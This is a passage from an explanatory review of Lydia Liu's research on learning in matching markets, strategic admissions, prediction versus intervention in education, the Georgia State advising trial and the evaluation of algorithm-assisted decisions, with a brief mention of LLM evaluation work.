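These random repeats prevent endless collisions. Suppose two employers both approach worker A, who prefers employer 1. Employer 2 switches to worker B, but so does employer 1, because it has never tried B. B prefers employer 2, so employer 1 goes back to A. Employer 2 also goes back to A, because it has never managed to hire A. Without randomness, they would repeat this cycle forever.

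If all workers rank employers identically, regret grows with log T, and the bound is polynomial in the size of the market. For arbitrary preferences, regret against the worst stable match grows with (log T)², multiplied by a factor that is exponential in a power of the number of employers. Even with the most favorable repeat probability, one part of this factor is about 17 billion for two employers and 10⁶⁸ for three. The theorem shows that the market eventually settles, but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

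In simulations, the algorithm did far better than the bound. Liu and her coauthors drew ten random markets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 20 employers, and ran them for up to 5,000 rounds. Larger markets took longer to settle, but the slowdown looked much milder than exponential. But random markets may be easier than the worst case. Earlier research had found that decentralized matching can be exponentially slow even when everyone knows their preferences.

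Employers also have less incentive to follow the algorithm when there is no platform. If all workers rank employers the same way, an employer that abandons the algorithm gains at most a logarithmic amount, because it can't influence the employers ranked above it. If workers' preferences are arbitrary, it can gain much more. In the paper's example, employer 3 wants a worker who prefers both of its rivals. Employer 3 hires employer 2's favorite for one round, so employer 2 turns to the worker employer 3 wants. Employer 1 then stays away from that worker, employer 2 returns to its favorite, and employer 3 hires the worker it wanted. It can repeat this every three rounds, and if that worker is valuable enough, its gain grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds.

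Later researchers removed the exponential factor. In *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, Kong and Li (2023) have employers explore until they know enough and then run Gale–Shapley themselves. Their bound uses the stronger benchmark, the best stable match, and holds without a platform or advance knowledge of Δ. In *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, Wang and Li (2025) match the known lower bound on regret for markets where all workers rank employers identically. With 5 employers, 100 workers and Δ of 0.1, and ignoring constants, Wang and Li's regret bound is 1,500 log T, compared with 10,000 log T for Kong and Li's.

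| Algorithm | Needs a platform | Benchmark | Order of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, Liu and colleagues | Yes | Best stable match | K log T/Δ² |
| Optimistic rankings, Liu and colleagues | Yes | Worst stable match | NK log T/Δ² |
| Conflict avoidance, Liu and colleagues | No | Worst stable match | (log T)²/Δ², times a factor exponential in a power of N |
| Kong and Li | No | Best stable match | K log T/Δ² |
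| Wang and Li, shared ranking only | No | The only stable match | N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ |

Both of Liu's papers assume a fixed set of participants with fixed preferences who repeatedly match one to one. Wang and Li list later studies that relax some of these assumptions by allowing for workers who can take several jobs, payments between the two sides, or payoffs that drift over time.

### Competing for a limited number of places

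In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) return to admissions, this time with a fixed number of places. An applicant's score depends on skill and effort. The school sees only the score and sets a chance of admission for each rank. Applicants weigh that chance against the effort required.

"Strategic Ranking" proves that when applicants all work to keep or improve their rank, their chances of admission end up the same as if they had been ranked by skill alone. The school can still influence how hard they work through its admissions rule. For example, with room for 20% of applicants, it could admit the top 20% outright or hold a lottery among the top 40%, giving each a one-in-two chance.

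With the functions the paper uses for its figures, applicants spend effort worth 65% of the total value of the places under outright admission and 39% under the lottery. The lottery lowers the average score of those admitted from 1.6 to about 1.0, which is bad for the school, but raises the average over all applicants from 0.32 to 0.40 because more people have a reason to try. A lottery open to everyone would be best for applicants because no one would make any effort.

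If the school can set only one cutoff and one chance of admission above it, its best policy is to admit everyone above the cutoff. If it can add another level with a different chance of admission, some randomness can benefit the school too. When the most skilled applicants are far ahead of the others, reserving a higher chance of admission for them makes them compete harder.

Randomizing can also reduce inequality. If one group attends poorer schools and gets a lower score from the same effort, its members must work harder than equally skilled rivals for the same chance of admission, and some lose their chance altogether. Lowering the cutoff and drawing lots narrows the gap in welfare between highly skilled applicants from the two groups. For a large class of skill distributions, it also never reduces the number of disadvantaged applicants admitted. The admitting school can do this without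 knowing anyone's background.

These results depend on the assumption that effort benefits applicants only by improving their chance of admission. If studying is useful in itself, a lottery that discourages it is less attractive. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) relaxes a different assumption, that applicants have a fixed skill ranking before they make any effort. In its model, a score depends only on effort and on noise that differs by group.

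## Evidence from education: interviews, a model of intervention and trial records

In her lending and admissions models, Liu had to assume how a decision affects the person it concerns. Education let her study those effects more directly. She started by interviewing education experts about machine learning research in their field. By 2025 she was working with the records of a *randomized controlled trial*, an experiment that randomly assigns who receives a treatment so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment.

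### Interviews with education experts

The interview study is Liu's 2023 article with Wang, Britton and Abebe, *Reimagining the Machine Learning Life Cycle to Improve Educational Outcomes of Students*. Liu's homepage gives the title of the first version, from 2021, as "Promises and Pitfalls of Machine Learning in Education". Liu and her coauthors asked education experts to assess papers from leading applied machine learning conferences of the previous decade. The papers covered tasks such as predicting dropout, assisting admissions and running large online courses. The experts judged whether the technical problem in each paper matched the educational purpose its authors had stated or implied.

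The mismatches were most noticeable at the start of a project, when researchers turn an educational goal into something a computer can predict, and at the end, when someone has to turn the predictions into interventions.

Suppose a college wants more of its students to earn degrees. A research team might reframe this goal as predicting who will not enroll next term, because the registrar already records that. The predictions may be accurate enough to publish, but the team has not asked why students leave or what the college could offer them. It has also counted every departure as a failure, even when a student transfers to a college that suits her better.

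Liu and her coauthors proposed adding both of these steps to the machine learning "life cycle", which usually runs from collecting data to testing a model. Their evidence is expert opinion about published papers, so it shows what computer scientists had chosen to work on but little about how any student fared. Some of these computer scientists may also have expected others to work out the interventions later.

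### Choosing which help to give

Even if a college intends to act on its predictions, they may not show it what to do. Liu and her Cornell colleagues examined this problem in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2024).

In the model, a person's outcome depends on several hidden states, such as being short of money or having poor study habits. An action changes a state and has a cost. Whoever chooses the action can learn about the states only through a limited number of measurements, such as a test or an interview question. A prediction of the outcome is also a measurement, but it combines all the states into one number. A measurement's value is the benefit of the actions it leads to, minus their costs.

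The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A university can predict perfectly which students will drop out. Half of them will leave because they can't pay, and the other half because they can't keep up with their courses. A grant solves the first problem and tutoring solves the second. The university values each extra graduate at $10,000.

| What the adviser knows | Best choice if each kind of help costs $2,000 | Net gain per student | Best choice if each costs $6,000 | Net gain per student |
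|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student will drop out | Give both | $6,000 | Give neither | $0 |
| The student will drop out, and why | Give the one that fits | $8,000 | Give the one that fits | $4,000 |

When help is cheap, an adviser who doesn't know the cause can give everyone both kinds, which wastes $2,000 per student. When help is expensive, the forecast is worth nothing, even though it is right about every student. It can't be made more accurate, but asking students about unpaid bills would help the adviser identify the cause.

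Liu and her coauthors prove that, in their model, predicting the outcome gives the greatest value from action only if a single action is decisive. In the example, if every flagged student were short of money, the adviser would always give a grant and gain nothing by asking why. If nine in ten were short of money, giving grants alone would yield $7,000 per student at the lower cost, close to the best possible result. How much a college loses by relying on forecasts therefore depends on how varied its students' problems are, which it could find out by interviewing a sample of them.

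The model assumes that the decision-maker already understands how each state affects the outcome, so the difficulty is not simply a result of poor knowledge about causes. Few advisers know as much as the model assumes. A forecast can still help an adviser decide whom to interview. If 40 students in 100 are at risk, a good forecast saves the adviser 60 conversations, and the adviser can learn what the forecast leaves out from the other 40.

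### The Georgia State trial

Liu could study such conversations because Georgia State University had kept records of them. In 2016, Georgia State and ten other large public universities began a trial of the program Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), with more than 10,000 students who came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college. Students in the treatment group had a dedicated adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students. The adviser regularly reviewed their degree plans and received software alerts when a student seemed to be struggling. Students in the control group had their university's ordinary advising.

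In *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues (2021) evaluated the program after four years. At Georgia State, treated students had a grade point average 0.16 points higher than the control group's and had earned about six more credits. In the six-year evaluation, which has the same title, Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023) found that 68% of Georgia State's treated students had graduated, compared with 61% of the control group (p = 0.018). The gain is seven percentage points, or about 11% in relative terms, so the "7%" in Schechtman and colleagues' *Discretion in the Loop* means percentage points.

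Black students accounted for nearly all of the gain. Their graduation rate was 70% with the program and 55% without it, while the rates for other students were 69% and 68%. The program did not consider race, but Rossman and colleagues found that Black students had received relatively more of the extra advising, which may partly explain the difference.

Across all eleven universities, the graduation rate was 70% in both groups. No university other than Georgia State had a significant gain, and at the University of California, Riverside, treated students were five percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled. Even if the program had no effect anywhere, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of the eleven universities would show a difference in graduation rates with a p-value as low as Georgia State's. But the evaluators had a reason to look at Georgia State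 separately, because it led the project and was the only university to continue the program for six years. The others stopped after three, and several had trouble carrying out the program as planned.

Schechtman and colleagues add that intensive advising was already the norm at Georgia State, which had cut its ordinary caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300. At the other universities, advisers kept leaving, and many of the universities could not consistently maintain the smaller caseloads. These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

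### Looking for the advisers' judgment

The trial compared the whole program with ordinary advising, so it can't separate the effect of the software from that of the advisers. Liu and Hannah Li of Columbia led a study of the advisers' role, with Kara Schechtman at Princeton and Benjamin Brandon and Jenise Stafford at Georgia State. Liu and Li met with the university's staff every two weeks for a year to learn how the program had worked.

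The researchers had data on 1,037 students, 520 of them in the treatment group. Five advisers had logged 5,269 meetings with the treated students. They ticked which of 20 kinds of intervention they had made and wrote 1,888 comments. Each meeting could lead to an *algorithm-assisted decision*, one made by a person who has seen an algorithm's prediction. The researchers wanted to know whether the advisers used knowledge that an algorithm would not have had.

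Schechtman and colleagues call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, if the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm couldn't see, and if it works better because of that choice. In one of their examples, a student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the adviser put together a schedule of classes in nearby buildings, which would do little for most students.

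They prove that records of actions and outcomes can't establish all this. In one version of the example in their proof, 40 of 80 students have a hidden need. The adviser notices it and helps all 40, who succeed, and also helps 20 of the others, of whom 10 succeed. Nobody succeeds without help. In a second version, there is no hidden need, and the adviser picks 60 students at random, five in six of whom succeed. Only the first adviser has shown any judgment, but the records are the same in both cases, with 60 students helped and 50 successes.

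The researchers therefore tested whether an adviser's action was still related to the student's outcome after accounting for the data that an algorithm could see. This relationship must exist if there is expert targeting, but it can also have other causes. They adapted the method from a test of doctors' predictions in medical triage.

The researchers paired students who looked almost identical at enrollment, with similar high school grades, test scores and family finances. They left out race because Georgia State's warning systems do not use it. For each pair, a computer then swapped the two students' interventions with a probability of one half, and it repeated this for the whole set of pairs 1,000 times. Swapping interventions between such similar students should preserve any connection with the outcome that the enrollment data explain, so if the real interventions match the outcomes better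 than almost all the shuffled ones do, some other connection must exist.

The cleaned data covered 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 8,385 interventions. They tested each of the 20 kinds of intervention in both directions, since an adviser may give the most help to students who are about to do badly. This made 40 tests for each outcome and time period. About two of those would pass at p < 0.05 by luck alone, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. Five kinds of intervention passed.

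| Intervention | Times used | What it was associated with | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing or reviewing a degree plan | 1,810 | GPA of 3.5 or more that term | 0.03996 |
| Recommending a schedule | 1,601 | Enrolling the next term | 0.03996 |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | 1,035 | GPA below 3.5 | 0.03996 |
| Warning about progress toward the degree | 666 | GPA below 3.5 | 0.04995 |
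| Correcting a schedule | 503 | GPA below 3.5 | 0.04995 |

These five kinds make up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, or 67%, which is the basis for the estimate that two in three were plausibly targeted with outside knowledge. The estimate counts every use of a kind that passed the test, including routine ones such as the schedules that advisers recommended to most students. It could also miss some real targeting, because the test has little power to detect it in rare interventions.

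The result for recommended schedules is the least secure. The advisers' comments show that students often asked for advice about the next term's classes, and a student who asks probably intends to come back anyway. One adviser also filled in the checklist inconsistently, so the researchers repeated the tests without that adviser's students. They describe the results as unchanged, but in their appendix the corrected p-value for recommended schedules rises to 0.16. Without this kind of intervention, the estimate falls from 67% to 48%.

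More generally, the analysis could count information already in the university's database as outside knowledge. Georgia State's historical risk scores were not available, so the researchers treated the algorithm as having only the data from enrollment. They left out the grades and credits that students earned later because the test is not designed for data that change over time. An adviser who warned a student after seeing a poor grade from the previous term would therefore appear to have information that an algorithm lacked.

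The comments provide separate evidence. Schechtman noted the reasons advisers gave in them for the five kinds of intervention and, for comparison, for three common kinds that had shown no sign of a connection. Advisers who warned students about their progress gave varied reasons, including trouble with a course, doubts about a major and plans to transfer. Those who told students to deal with financial problems, one of the three comparison kinds, were mostly responding to an unpaid bill. But 109 of the 166 reasons for telling a student to make an appointment concerned low engagement, usually a missed appointment or none booked, which scheduling software could also record.

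The comments also help explain why three of the five kinds of intervention were associated with low grades. These students had often missed meetings, lost their housing or been dropped from their courses for not paying, so the advisers were probably responding to trouble rather than causing it. None of the first-year interventions passed the test for enrollment or graduation after four years. The study makes a good case that these advisers knew and used information that isn't in enrollment data, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in graduation came from this knowledge. The researchers suggest that future trials assign students to advisers at random and record the algorithm's predictions.

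### How a trial can change the decisions it measures

Random assignment is difficult when a person makes the final decision, because seeing a prediction in one case may influence that person's decisions in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding whether to detain people before trial saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. The analysis assumed that seeing the score in one case did not influence the judge's decision in another.

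Raji and Liu argue that a judge who wants to be consistent may not switch between two ways of deciding. In their model, when the score's recommendation conflicts with the judge's own view, the judge follows it with a probability J, which can change as the trial goes on. They consider three ways in which this might happen:

- **Exposure:** J rises with the share of past cases in which the judge saw a score.
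- **Capacity:** J falls as the judge sees more "high risk" scores, because there is a limit to how many a person can act on.
- **Trust:** J falls as the judge sees more of the algorithm's mistakes.

In a simple version of the exposure model, the judge ignores the score until it has appeared in more than a certain share of cases. Suppose that share is 60%, and the judge and the score disagree in one case in five. A trial that shows the score in every second case stays below 60%, so it would find no effect. If the court then showed the judge the score in every case, a fifth of the judge's decisions would change.

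The capacity and trust models can produce the opposite error. A judge who sees half as many warnings, or half as many mistakes, during the trial may follow the score more willingly than after the court adopts it everywhere. A trial's designers also affect J when they choose the algorithm and the cutoff for "high risk".

Raji and Liu prove that all three models violate the assumption that cases are independent. They also used the Dane County data to simulate trials with different designs, and found that the design changed both the judge's decisions and the estimated effect of the score. The simulation depends on their models of the judge, and data from a single judge who saw the score in half of all cases can't show which model, if any, is right. To find out, researchers could show different judges the score in different shares of their cases, as economists do with a treatment they expect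 to affect people who did not receive it.

The Georgia State trial avoided part of this problem because its specially trained advisers worked only with treated students. But each adviser had about 150 students. Under the capacity model, advisers with 300 students each would probably act on a smaller share of the same software's alerts.

Liu, Raji and Angela Zhou contributed equally as lead authors to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the working paper from the Banff workshop. It divides the study of predictive systems into the design of the model, the evaluation of its effects and its use in an actual office. Liu and colleagues also ask organizations to count the full cost of owning a predictive system, including the staff and money it diverts from other possible improvements.

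They illustrate mixed results in education by comparing the gain at Georgia State with an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout, which suggested weak effects or none. They don't mention there that the eleven universities together showed no gain, which would have illustrated their point about local conditions better than the comparison with Wisconsin. They are more careful about criminal justice, where courts often adopted risk scores alongside other reforms, so it is hard to tell how much of any later drop in pretrial jailing is due to the scores.

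Liu's two 2025 papers on large language models are also about evaluation. According to *Beyond Scores* (2026), Castleman, Nadeem, Namjoshi and Liu argued that two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathOdyssey, did not reliably assess the leading models of the time. In *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025), Berman, Kansal and Liu found that answers from the larger of two Llama 3.1 models contained 97% of the expected keywords in English and 69% in Hebrew. For the smaller model, the figures were 94% and 27%.
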